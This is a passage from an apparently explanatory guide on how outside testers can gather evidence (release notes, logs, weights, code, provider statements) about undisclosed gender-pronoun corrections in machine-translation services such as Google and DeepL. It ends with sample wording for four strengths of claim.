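| Logs | Which model and which later steps handled a particular request | The purpose of those steps |
| Code and live settings | Whether a rule exists and is switched on | Whether the model's own choices have changed too |
| Model weights | What the model produces before any later step | Why the model learned to produce it |
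| Internal documents | What the provider intended, knew and decided to disclose | Whether the system works as intended |

Release notes are the easiest evidence to obtain beyond the outputs themselves. Google Cloud's *AutoML Translation release notes* contain dated entries for a product that lets customers train their own translation models. Google says it will also send "major changes" to a mailing list, but it decides which changes are major, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the handling of pronouns has not changed.

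A company's confirmation is more useful when it is more specific. Google told AlgorithmWatch that it translated through English, a mechanism that others could test. A statement such as "We continually improve our models" would be less useful because it would fit every cause in the table of rival explanations.

Comparing the outputs of old and new versions of a model is the cleanest experiment an outsider can run. If the new version writes "he or she" and the old one still writes "he", the difference came with the new version. If the old version wrote "he" last spring but both now write "he or she", the provider may have added a step that applies to both, or updated the old version without renaming it.

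To use a service's logs, the tester needs to identify a particular request. DeepL's *Retrieve Supported Languages*, a reference page for one function of its API, describes an identifier in each response that users can quote to the company's support staff. If translation responses also include one, the tester should save it. A log entry that recorded "He is an engineer" before a processing step and "He or she is an engineer" after it would show how the service handled that sentence.

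Inspecting code and weights together can answer the design question most fully. The inspector runs the model on its own and compares its translations with those of the live service. If the model already produces "he or she", no later rule was needed. If it produces "he" and the service returns "he or she", something changed the translation after the model produced it, and the inspector should be able to find the cause in the code. The inspector also needs the live settings, because the code can contain a rule that is switched off. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies could allow this work on their own premises or through a restricted interface, so that the weights never leave their servers.

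The tester also has to make sure that the provider made the change. Fairslator, which sells tools for correcting bias in machine translation, offers to rewrite gender in finished translations for other businesses and says this can happen "invisibly". A tester who reached DeepL or Google through a translation platform that used such a tool might attribute the platform's correction to DeepL or Google.

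### Wording for four strengths of claim

A report should make the strongest claim that its evidence supports. The provider in these example sentences, "Service A", is invented, as are the dates and figures.

1. **Outputs changed.** "Between March and October, the share of 'he or she' in Service A's translations of 240 Finnish sentences rose from 4% to 21%." The tester needs the same probes, access route and settings in both rounds, several runs to measure ordinary variation, a stable control model, and saved translations that someone else can relabel.

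2. **The change was undisclosed.** "No public statement found by 1 November covers this change for Finnish-to-English translation through the API." This also requires a search of the provider's announcements, release notes and archived help pages from the period. The report should list the pages searched and mention any general announcement of a new model.

3. **The pattern resembles a targeted correction.** "The change was largely confined to the word 'engineer', which is more likely with a targeted gender correction than with ordinary retraining. These tests cannot distinguish a rule from fine-tuning." The tester needs results for synonyms, other wording and other language pairs, and a calibration that shows how often the same pattern appears without a correction.

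4. **The provider added a rule.** "In June, Service A added a rule that replaces 'he' with 'he or she' after translation when the sentence mentions an engineer." Outputs alone cannot support this sentence. It needs a specific confirmation from the provider, logs of the text before and after the step together with a record of when the step went live, or code with the matching deployment records. Adding "to reduce gender bias" requires evidence of the provider's purpose, and adding "secretly" requires evidence that the provider decided to withhold it.
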